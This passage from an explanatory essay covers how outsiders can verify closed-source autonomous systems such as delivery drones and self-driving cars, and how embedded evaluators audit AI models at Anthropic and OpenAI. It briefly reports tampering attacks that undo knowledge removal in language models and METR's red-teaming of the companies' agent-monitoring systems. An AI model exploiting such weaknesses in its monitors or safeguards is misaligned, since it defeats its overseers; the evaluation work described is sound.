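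Porter and colleagues describe two ways to get such a model. If the software is made of separate modules with meaningful inputs and outputs, testers can derive the model from the design. If it is one large neural network, they have to vary the inputs systematically and record what happens, preferably inside the network as well. Refusing to explain the software rules out the first method, and refusing to allow instrumentation severely limits the second.

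Recorded data are only a partial remedy. A drone that can't identify an object might fly closer for a better view, but a recording made from somewhere else can't show what it would see there. A simulator can respond to the drone's decisions, provided it reproduces everything that influences the drone. Testers who don't know how the drone decides also don't know what influences it, so they can't tell whether the simulator meets this condition. Live tests avoid this problem, but they are expensive and may be unsafe.

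The study recommends that testers obtain rights to the decision-making and learning software and to the data it generates. Porter and colleagues expect resistance because these rights conflict with the developers' interests, and they say the department has historically failed to secure them. Without the rights, they say, testers must either test exhaustively, which is impossible in practice, or accept an unknown risk.

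The study doesn't give the names or number of the programs, so it can't establish how common refusals are. Its description of the consequences is still convincing, because an evaluator can't model the delivery drone without knowing its rule for handling a lost signal.

Five years later, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) included formal verification among its 29 methods. It recommends model checking, theorem proving, static analysis and runtime verification to provide evidence alongside tests. It lists three real drawbacks. Expertise and tools cost money, large systems need a lot of computation, and the methods are poorly suited to complex interactions with the physical world. It does not list the need for a complete model and access to the software. It also treats the result as a proof about the system itself, not about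 a model.

A separate section on black-box components attributes their opacity to machine learning and to the complexity of some software, and doesn't discuss code that a supplier keeps secret. In its example, a car's vision software might stop the car whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. The Department of Defense recommends ten methods for such components, but formal verification isn't one of them. The methods include adversarial testing, continued testing after delivery, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a simpler, verified controller.

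The omission is reasonable for a large vision network, because nobody can write a formula that defines what a stop sign looks like. But for a rule-based flight controller from a closed supplier, it means giving up a method that would work if the supplier shared the code. The ten methods don't remove the need for access either. One of them, cognitive instrumentation, records what happens inside the decision software, which the programs that Porter and colleagues describe had refused to allow.

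Capacity for independent military testing has also shrunk. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number, and ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Even with full rights to a system's code, the office would need people to read it, and manually checking the shared variables in Toyota's software alone would have taken months.

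### The vendors' reasons

Vendors have serious reasons to keep their software closed. Its control algorithms may distinguish a product from its competitors, and an engineer who has studied them can't forget them after moving to another company. NASA's engineers took similar precautions, encrypting their analysis tools and intermediate results because they were working on Toyota's computers.

Access to source code also raises a security concern, because it helps an attacker find weaknesses. Someone who knows how the delivery drone reacts to a lost signal might force it down by jamming reception in the right place. Keeping the code secret doesn't remove the weakness, and an attacker can discover some of it by experiment. But secrecy may delay an attack, which can matter a great deal for military systems.

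Openness can also create legal risks. Barr describes his work as building on NASA's review, so a study that Toyota had supported later helped the company's opponents in court. A company's lawyers may conclude that cooperating with an investigation will help future plaintiffs. The prospect of a lawsuit partly benefits the public, because it gives companies a reason to find defects themselves, but it also discourages them from opening their code voluntarily.

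Vendors often offer evidence about how they wrote the code instead of the code itself. Assessors examine how the company sets requirements, reviews changes and tests each version. This takes much less time than reading the program, and a good process should also improve later updates. Toyota, for example, had 81 pages of coding rules and reported about 11 million hours of testing on individual modules and 35 million miles of testing on complete systems between 2005 and 2010.

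But a written rule doesn't show whether programmers followed it. One of Toyota's rules required every switch statement, which chooses between several cases, to include a default for when none of them applies. NASA counted 343 switch statements and only 238 defaults, so at least 105 statements broke the rule. NASA's engineers point out that such a violation isn't necessarily dangerous. Like failing to specify what the drone does in the air at charge 0, it matters only if the missing case can occur, and someone has to examine the code to find out whether it can.

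These reasons justify strict conditions on who sees the software and where, and Toyota's guarded rooms met many of those conditions. But they don't give a verifier a way to establish, without access to the software, that a model covers every behaviour.

### What vehicle authorities may inspect

Authorities differ in how much of a car's software they can examine before the car goes on sale. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the manufacturer submits a description of the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer may keep more detailed confidential analyses on its own premises, but must open them for inspection. The authority also assesses the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested. Under this process, the authority largely assesses documents, processes and performance.

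The European Union gives authorities a stronger right of access. Its general regulation on vehicle approval, adopted in 2018, entitles approval authorities and the technical services that test for them to see the software and algorithms they consider necessary. They can also demand enough documentation to understand how these work. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation adds tests and an assessment of the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety management. The right of access doesn't oblige an authority to check the code or prove anything about it.

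In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles. It allows the government to demand information from the companies responsible for the vehicles and, with a warrant, to search premises. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent further ones. These powers could give access to source code, though how much they reveal will depend on how the government uses them.

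The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which contain no general test of how well an automated driving system makes decisions. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects, demand documents and inspect premises. An investigation can obtain a great deal, but it may come late. In the Toyota inquiry, NASA's engineers saw the code eight years after electronic throttle control had reached the Camry in the 2002 model year.

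None of these rules requires a formal proof. An EU authority could ask for the material needed for a proof, but it would have to find the engineers and time to use it.

### The same dispute about AI models

Companies offer many AI models only through a question-and-answer interface. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with only this black-box access can't study components separately, have difficulty tracing the cause of a failure, and may draw misleading conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. Porter and colleagues make much the same complaints about military systems.

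With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input affects the output. To test the drone's camera network, the auditor could start with an image of a person at the landing site and compute which pixels to change so that the network misses the person. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate this from many queries. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To protect the developer, they suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, some of which resemble Toyota's arrangements with NASA.

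Later experiments support the part of the argument about weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied language models that had been trained to remove dangerous knowledge. They could undo even leading removal methods within 16 steps of additional training. An auditor who could only question the models might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

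This kind of access makes the search for failures more effective but not exhaustive. Even with all the weights, an auditor can't yet prove how a large language model will behave in every conversation. For the drone's rule-based autonomy, by contrast, access to the code can allow a verifier to prove how the software will behave, rather than only test a sample of cases. The case for opening software to verifiers is therefore strongest for conventional control code, such as the code Toyota kept in guarded rooms.

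## What test results show when the code is closed

A tester without access to a drone's code can still fly it many times and count the failures. Even if there are none, the tester can use the number of flights to calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose the drone fails on each flight with probability p, independently of all other flights. The probability that n flights in a row succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

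(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the tester can reject any failure rate above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, because a system with a higher rate would have a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred flights without incident therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent. A drone that crashes on one flight in 40 would still produce such a record about 8 per cent of the time.

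To support a claim of at most one failure in a million flights, the tester needs about 3 million flights without a failure. At 1,000 flights a day, that takes more than eight years. If one flight fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million flights in total.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) puts the required reliability for self-driving cars at around 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. The paper also cites a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who found that demonstrating safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving.

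### Which runs count

The test flights have to be a random sample of the flights the drone will make in service. If one delivery in 100 goes to the city centre but the tester flies only in the suburbs, a drone that crashes on every delivery to the centre could pass all 3 million tests and still have a failure rate of one in 100 in service. Simulated driving has the same problem. The ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so a car on random routes will rarely meet one.

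The flights also have to be independent. Suppose the tester makes 100 flights a day, and the day's weather alone decides whether the drone fails. All 100 flights then succeed or fail together, so 3 million flights count as only 30,000 independent ones and support a failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Repeating the same simulated flight adds no evidence if the simulator and the software always react the same way.

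After each software update, the count of test flights starts again from zero unless someone can show that the change is irrelevant. The developer can compare the two versions of the code and may find that only a message to the customer changed. An outside tester sees at most a new version number. A fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day and receives an update every month never completes more than about 31,000 flights on one version, which again supports only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so even the developer may be unable to identify a part that stayed the same.

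### Inferring what happens between tests

Testers normally try a few conditions and infer how the system will behave in others. This works well for an aircraft's flight performance, because engineers know which factors determine it. Porter and colleagues explain that engineers can test near the edges of the safe range and conclude that the aircraft is also safe in between. Decision software can follow completely different rules from one product to the next, so testers can't make the same kind of inference about a closed system.

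In one example, a car learns to drive on roads where the ground rises at the edge, as it does at a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the edge by that rise. It would then pass its tests on wide and narrow roads, by day and by night, but on a road beside a cliff it would detect no rise and drive over the edge.

The successful tests were equally consistent with the car recognising road edges and with it recognising rising ground. More tests on roads with kerbs would not have shown which one it recognised.

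Porter and colleagues point out that the car applies the same rule at the cliff as it did before, and that the tester was wrong about what the rule was. They therefore advise testers to look for any behaviour they can't predict, including good behaviour, instead of only for failures. An operator can plan around a drone that always drifts left in strong wind, but if nobody understands why a drone lands well, the operator can't know where it will stop doing so.

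Li and colleagues examined how far such inferences hold for eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end systems that rely on neural networks. In simulation, the car must cross or join a lane while a second car approaches and a third stands further along the route. The manoeuvre gets easier as the other two cars get further away. An autopilot that manages a hard case should therefore manage every easier one. If so, the tester would need to try only the hardest.

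Five of the eight, including all four end-to-end autopilots, broke this rule by passing a harder case but behaving unsafely in an easier one. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases. Details that should make no difference also mattered. LMDrive, an end-to-end autopilot, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point, but waited when the researchers added another car behind that car, at 45 metres.

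Starting a test partway through a manoeuvre could also change the result. In one test, CARLA's built-in autopilot started at 5 metres per second, with the other car 27.6 metres from the crossing point, and crossed the junction safely. During that run, it reached 6.3 metres per second when the other car was 20.75 metres away. When a new test started from that situation, the autopilot accelerated more slowly and the cars collided. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven when braking. A likely reason is that an autopilot's next action depends on more than the positions and speeds an observer can see, for instance on a plan it made a second earlier.

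These results come from simulation, and a commercial robotaxi may be more consistent. But a tester who can't inspect its software has no reason to assume that it is. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible unless developers design autopilots to be consistent from the start, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could ensure this for end-to-end systems.

### Searching for failures

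Since random tests rarely hit a rare failure, testers also search for failures deliberately. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review methods that need only a simulator and a copy of the software that runs in it. For the delivery drone, a search might go like this:

1. The tester writes the requirement as a formula, here G(not nofly), and chooses what to vary, such as the wind speed and the moment when reception fails.
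2. The simulator flies the drone under one combination of these settings and records its path.
3. A program gives the path a score for how close it came to violating the formula.
4. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next combination.
5. If a path violates the formula, the tester adds it to a list of failures. The search continues until the time runs out.

The usual score is the robustness of the temporal-logic formula. For "always", it is the lowest value during the run, and for "eventually" the highest. The robustness of G(not nofly) is therefore the drone's smallest distance from the zone, and it is negative if the drone enters. Four runs might look like this:

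| Run | Wind (metres per second) | Reception fails after (seconds) | Robustness (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 42 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 9 | 25 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 32 | −6 |

A tester who recorded only "pass" or "fail" would see no difference between the first three runs. The scores show that stronger wind and a later loss of reception both bring the drone closer to the zone, so the optimiser can try even stronger wind and an even later loss.

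When a requirement combines several quantities, the robustness score can depend on only one of them. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at a given moment is the larger of the two margins by which the aircraft exceed these limits. If they are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margins are 3,500 and 50, so the score is 3,500. Reducing the vertical distance wouldn't change the score, so the optimiser would get no information about vertical movements. Testers can rescale the quantities, but Corso and colleagues note that this requires knowing their ranges, which may not be possible in advance.

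A search may also return a failure that happens only in a hurricane, so testers can look for the most likely failure instead, using estimates of how often each kind of wind or signal loss occurs. With the same estimates, they can calculate the overall probability of failure from far fewer runs than the rule of three requires. Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 10,000, and the drone enters the zone in 20 of 1,000 simulated flights with such gusts. Gusts then cause about two violations per million flights. Ordinary random simulation would need about 10 million flights to produce 20 violations. But the result depends on the gust estimate and the simulator, and it leaves out any cause of failure that the testers didn't simulate.

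### Finding where behaviour changes

A research group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory works on tests for unmanned vehicles and searches for the conditions under which a vehicle's behaviour changes. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that military test ranges can carry out only a very limited number of live tests, so the choice of tests matters a great deal. The most informative tests lie near the points where a small change in the environment can make the vehicle fail, which Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) call performance boundaries in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*.

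The delivery drone has such a boundary at 45 per cent charge, where it turns for home. Suppose a tester who can't see the code wants to find this boundary for 100 different distances to the customer. Trying every whole percentage from 1 to 100 at each distance takes 10,000 simulated flights. If the tester starts with one charge at which the drone turns back and one at which it flies on, and repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range, seven flights per distance are enough, or 700 in total.

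Real scenarios have many more settings. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that runs a simulation, measures how well the vehicle did, and uses the result to choose the next scenario. It aims to find the boundaries where the vehicle's behaviour changes with as few simulations as possible. Another program then groups the scenarios by type of outcome and picks out those that best show the change. According to Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, statistical models predict where the boundaries lie. Naval test facilities use the software to find conditions that cause faults in the safety behaviour of underwater vehicles.

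This approach gives an outsider some of the knowledge that Porter and colleagues want testers to have. A boundary that stays at 45 per cent whatever the wind and distance strongly suggests a fixed battery rule. But halving the interval works only if it contains a single boundary. If the drone also misbehaved between 71 and 73 per cent, the tester would probably never try those values. Li and colleagues found this kind of irregularity when unsafe results appeared among easier cases.

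### From the simulator to the track

A failure in a simulator may be the fault of the simulator or another driver. Li and colleagues collected figures on who caused the accidents that various search tools produced. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents produced by the tool AV-Fuzzer, and all 1,109 in one random test. So someone has to examine each failure before counting it against the car.

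Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated results on a test track in California. Their car, a Lincoln running the Apollo 3.5 autopilot, had to turn right while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the dummy started, how far it walked before stopping, and how long it hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the dummy. The car violated this requirement in 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases.

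The researchers chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Smallest distance in simulation (metres) | Track runs | Smallest distance on the track (metres) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 1.91 to 2.23 | 8 | 1.58 to 6.19 | 5 |
| Safe, but near unsafe cases | 3 | 4.05 to 5.85 | 10 | 1.94 to 14.38 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5.45 to 5.95 | 5 | 2.79 to 9.00 | 0 |

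Five of the eight runs that the simulation had marked as dangerous were dangerous in reality, and in one the car hit the dummy. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. The search was worthwhile because a purely random selection would probably have used up that time on harmless cases.

The evidence that "safe" in simulation means safe on the track is much weaker. Of 15 track runs of scenarios that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe, which is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 28 per cent. In that run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, against 5.85 metres in simulation. Fremont and colleagues say their simulator isn't accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

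They could also find out why the car failed, because Apollo's software is open and they could replay what it had perceived and planned. Before the collision, it had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In most of the other unsafe runs, it had switched back and forth between giving way and driving on. With a closed autopilot, they would have seen the same collision without knowing whether perception or planning had caused it.

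### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, the result tells us only about the situations it tried. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates driving tests directly from traffic rules written in temporal logic. A rule such as "if the car overtakes a bicycle, it keeps a safe distance" can be tested only if the car actually overtakes one. The researchers divided the conditions of their rules into 15 feasible situations and tried to produce them in the CARLA simulator with two driving systems. The tool produced 12 of them, while random traffic produced five, even with ten times as many vehicles.

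No method got either system to overtake through the opposite lane, because neither had learned to do so. A report of "no violations" of the overtaking rule would therefore have been true, but it would not have shown whether either system could follow the rule while overtaking. The study measured which situations occurred and did not determine how many faults such tests would reveal.

*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) uses a model checker to construct test situations. The model checker receives a simplified model of the traffic and the claim that a certain situation, such as two lane changes in a particular order, can never occur. The CARLA simulator then plays out the model checker's counterexample with the real driving software, and a monitor checks whether the car obeyed the requirement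 and whether the intended situation arose. The model of the car can be incomplete here, because the verdict comes from the simulated run and a missing behaviour can only make the tests less useful.

The rule of three's upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate requires a random sample of real operation, but an optimiser searching for failures deliberately chooses unusual cases. A thorough search that finds no failure in 10,000 runs is encouraging, but nobody can convert that result into a failure rate without further assumptions.

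The optimiser also needs near misses to guide it, and some failures give none. If the drone's flight controller enters a hidden mode only after a rare series of sensor faults, the robustness score may stay at 42 metres in every run until one triggers that mode. Without a known limit on the number of hidden states in the software, no finite number of runs can rule out such a mode. So a search can find real failures and give a good idea of where they cluster, but it can't show that it has found them all.

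### Operating records

A long operating record, such as the miles robotaxis have driven, could still be better evidence than a proof about a model. The record comes from the actual machine in actual traffic, with dirty sensors, ageing batteries, careless pedestrians and other conditions that an engineer might leave out of a model. If the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same roads, a regulator has good reason to give that more weight than a proof.

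This argument is convincing for fairly common events. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles should have had about 100 events of a kind that happens once per million miles, which is enough to estimate their rate to within about 20 per cent. For an event that happens once per 100 million miles, the expected number is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the record contains none.

Toyota tested complete systems for 35 million miles, but even that much testing can miss a rare fault. A fault that occurs once per 100 million miles would have had a 70 per cent chance of never appearing in those tests. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year, it would occur about 100 times a year.

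The conditions for the rule of three apply to operating records too. Miles in one city are weak evidence about another with different weather and roads, and miles on last year's software count only if the update didn't matter. Cars in a fleet also run the same software, so their miles aren't fully independent. If satellite positioning fails across a region for the first time, all the cars there face a situation missing from the record and may fail in the same way. Li and colleagues object that distance alone doesn't show how well the driving covered real-life situations. The company also usually holds the data, so outsiders have to trust its account of what counts as an incident.

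Building a track record also exposes people to a system before anyone knows how safe it is. Porter and colleagues suggest introducing the system gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The operator would first use only the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system logged what it would have done with the riskier ones. This would reveal many bad decisions without anyone getting hurt, although the log couldn't show how other people would have reacted to those decisions.

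A large record is better than a proof for estimating the overall accident rate of an unchanged system in familiar conditions. It is much weaker evidence that the drone will never enter the no-fly zone, whatever happens to its signal. Three million deliveries may include only a handful where the signal failed just before a turn. A proof about the code covers all of these cases, provided the flight controller and sensors behave as modeled. Access to the code would also make the record more useful, because a verifier who can show that an update leaves the landing logic unchanged can keep counting the old flights as evidence about that logic.

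## Ways to check a closed system without publishing its code

A vendor that won't publish its code can still support a guarantee. The buyer can sometimes build the drone so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the closed part. Otherwise, the vendor can make a precise promise about that part, show its code to a few people in confidence, or use cryptography to prove something about the code.

### A verified monitor around unverified autonomy

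The standard design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in engineering work, credits to Lui Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified primary controller that normally runs the machine, a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response, and a monitor that selects which controller's output reaches the machine.

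Suppose the delivery drone is flying straight towards the no-fly zone. Every half second (ε = 0.5), the monitor reads the distance d to the boundary and the speed v. Until the next reading, the autonomy may command anything, but the motors can't accelerate the drone by more than A = 2 metres per second squared, and the backup can always brake at b = 4. In the worst case, the drone speeds up for the whole half second and only then brakes. The monitor therefore leaves the autonomy in control only if

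d ≥ vε + ½Aε² + (v + Aε)² / (2b)

At 10 metres per second, the right-hand side is 5 + 0.25 + 15.125, or about 20.4 metres. If the position reading can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor's threshold must be 23.4 metres.

The proof uses the inductive invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), which means that the drone can still stop before the boundary. If the monitor's condition is true, the invariant will still hold at the next check, half a second later, whatever the closed software does in the meantime. If the condition is false, the backup brakes, and the drone stops in time because the invariant holds at that moment. The proof covers flights of any length and doesn't refer to the vendor's code.

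A similar rule protects the battery. In the drone's model, each step uses at most 5 per cent of a full charge, and a descent from its maximum height takes four steps. If the backup starts landing the drone as soon as the charge falls to 25 per cent, the drone touches down with at least 5 per cent left. The engineers have to prove the two rules together, because wind could push a descending drone over the boundary.

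The guarantee now depends on the sensors and the physics. Suppose a strong tailwind reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared. The drone just passes a check at 20.4 metres, accelerates to 11 metres per second, and fails the next check with 15.1 metres left. It needs about 30 metres to stop, so it stops about 15 metres inside the zone. A wrong position reading can also let the drone enter the zone, and if the monitor shares a satellite receiver with the autonomy, one bad reading affects both. *GURU* cites a similar concern from the nuclear industry, where the usual defence against a fault shared by identical copies is to use different designs.

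ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives monitors from a hybrid-systems proof. One of them checks whether the machine still moves as the model predicts. After half a second of braking, the drone should have slowed by 2 metres per second. If it has slowed by only 1, the monitor detects that the model is wrong. But by then the drone has less than 10 metres left and needs 25 to stop, so the engineers would have to provide a more drastic fallback or a larger margin.

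The backup's commands also have to reach the motors. The closed flight controller with the undocumented mode ignores commands when it loses reception, so it would ignore the backup's too. Runtime assurance doesn't require reading the code, but somebody needs access to the wiring to give the backup a separate connection to the motors, which the vendor's hardware may not provide.

A good backup controller may be too complex to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace verification of the backup with checks during operation. Before a drone carries out a command from its main controller, the backup must supply a plan for what to do next, such as braking for three seconds and landing. A checker calculates whether the command followed by the plan is safe. If it is, the drone carries out the command and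 stores the plan. If a later check fails, the drone follows the last stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe without any internal information about either controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally produce unsafe commands still prevent collisions between F-16 aircraft. The checker does need a correct model of how the aircraft move.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) extends the approach to formulas like those for the drone. The backup can guarantee the specification indefinitely within a certain region, and the main controller may leave that region only after showing that it is safe to do so. A small region is easier to prepare, but the main controller must then show more during the flight.

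Runtime assurance has had more practical use than the other remedies. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with a system that takes over from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behavior of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. *GURU* lists work on runtime assurance for flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, to complement checks at design time.

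### Contracts between components

A monitor can only guard against problems that its sensors can detect, and it can stop the drone but can't ensure that the parcel is delivered. If the integrator (the company that assembles the drone) needs the closed module to perform a task, it can ask the vendor for a contract. In verification, a contract pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it does. For example, the flight controller's vendor might guarantee that the drone starts descending within one second of a landing command, assuming that the wind stays below 12 metres per second.

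The vendor uses its own code to prove that the module satisfies the contract. The integrator proves that the rest of the drone meets the specification P when combined with any module that provides G. In a common notation:

⟨A⟩ module ⟨G⟩ and ⟨G⟩ rest ⟨P⟩ ⇒ ⟨A⟩ drone ⟨P⟩

The integrator models the module as one rule, "after a landing command, the drone descends", without seeing its code. This rule excludes the flight into the zone, which had made the earlier proof fail. The vendor can update the module without invalidating the integrator's proof, as long as the new version satisfies the same contract.

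Contracts that depend on each other can both hold even when neither guarantee is met. Suppose the navigation module guarantees a position error below 3 metres if the speed stays below 15 metres per second, and the flight controller guarantees that speed if the position error stays below 3 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second with an error of 50 metres satisfies both contracts, because neither assumption is met. The reasoning becomes sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each module keeps its guarantee for one more step whenever the other has kept its own so far, because then neither can be the first to fail.

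Suppose the vendor checked its guarantee only with a signal available, and the module holds its heading when the signal fails. The first premise is then false, and the drone can fly into the zone, as with the incomplete manual. The integrator can't notice this beforehand. The contract doesn't prevent the incursion, though it may settle who pays for the damage, and it gives investigators a precise statement to check.

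Because the guarantee is precise, a monitor can check it while the system runs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines contracts with the Simplex architecture to do this. On the drone, the monitor could check the altitude one second after each landing command and, if the drone isn't descending, have the backup controller brake. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers 10 metres while the monitor waits and 12.5 while it brakes. A route at least 22.5 metres from the zone is therefore safe even if the vendor's guarantee is false, and the integrator relies on the guarantee only to deliver parcels.

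In HACMS, a US military research programme that began in 2012, a team from Rockwell Collins used contracts to analyse the software architecture of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. But Boeing took part in the project, so this example is little evidence of how well contracts would work with a vendor that had something to hide.

### Inspection in confidence

A buyer can send someone to inspect a vendor's software instead of relying on the vendor's claims. The best time to secure the right to do this is before the purchase, while vendors are still competing. Under US defence procurement rules, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid for its development. If a company developed its autonomy software with its own money, the government usually gets only restricted rights unless it negotiates more.

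The buyer can also own the interfaces and leave the modules closed. The US Air Force has done this for its planned uncrewed combat aircraft through its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. When the government defines the messages between modules, testers can record them, engineers can insert a monitor, and the buyer can replace a module if its vendor won't cooperate. But the messages don't show how a module will behave the first time reception fails.

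In code escrow, a neutral company stores the source code and releases it under agreed conditions, typically if the vendor goes bankrupt. This protects customers who need to maintain the software, but the release may come years too late for a safety proof. Escrow could be more useful for checking that a drone runs the stored code. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same code, the escrow company can compile its copy and compare the result with the program on the drone.

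A secure reading room, like those Toyota provided for NASA's engineers, gives a verifier enough access to build a model and run a model checker. The verifier could then publish the property, the assumptions and the result without the code. Everyone else would have to trust the verifier's competence and honesty, and the vendor's statement that the code in the room matches the code in the product.

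AI companies are now trying a version of this. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed the company to using embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly.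 The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture would rule out formal verification, because a proof about a neural network depends on how its layers are arranged as well as on its weights.

Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

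OpenAI's programme began later and offers less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has a team of six for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

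Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' narrow scope and their lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The terms Apollo describes support the critics, since assessors need permission to have substantive conversations with OpenAI staff and few employees would.

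Testers with this kind of access have found real problems. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026, each about three weeks long, in which its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities both times. One exercise took place in March, before either company had made its pledge.

The public may still be unable to check the conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rests on a separate agreement, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown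 Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That is a serious reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

Vendors have to trust evaluators to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive models by codenames. It has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

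### Proofs that keep the code secret

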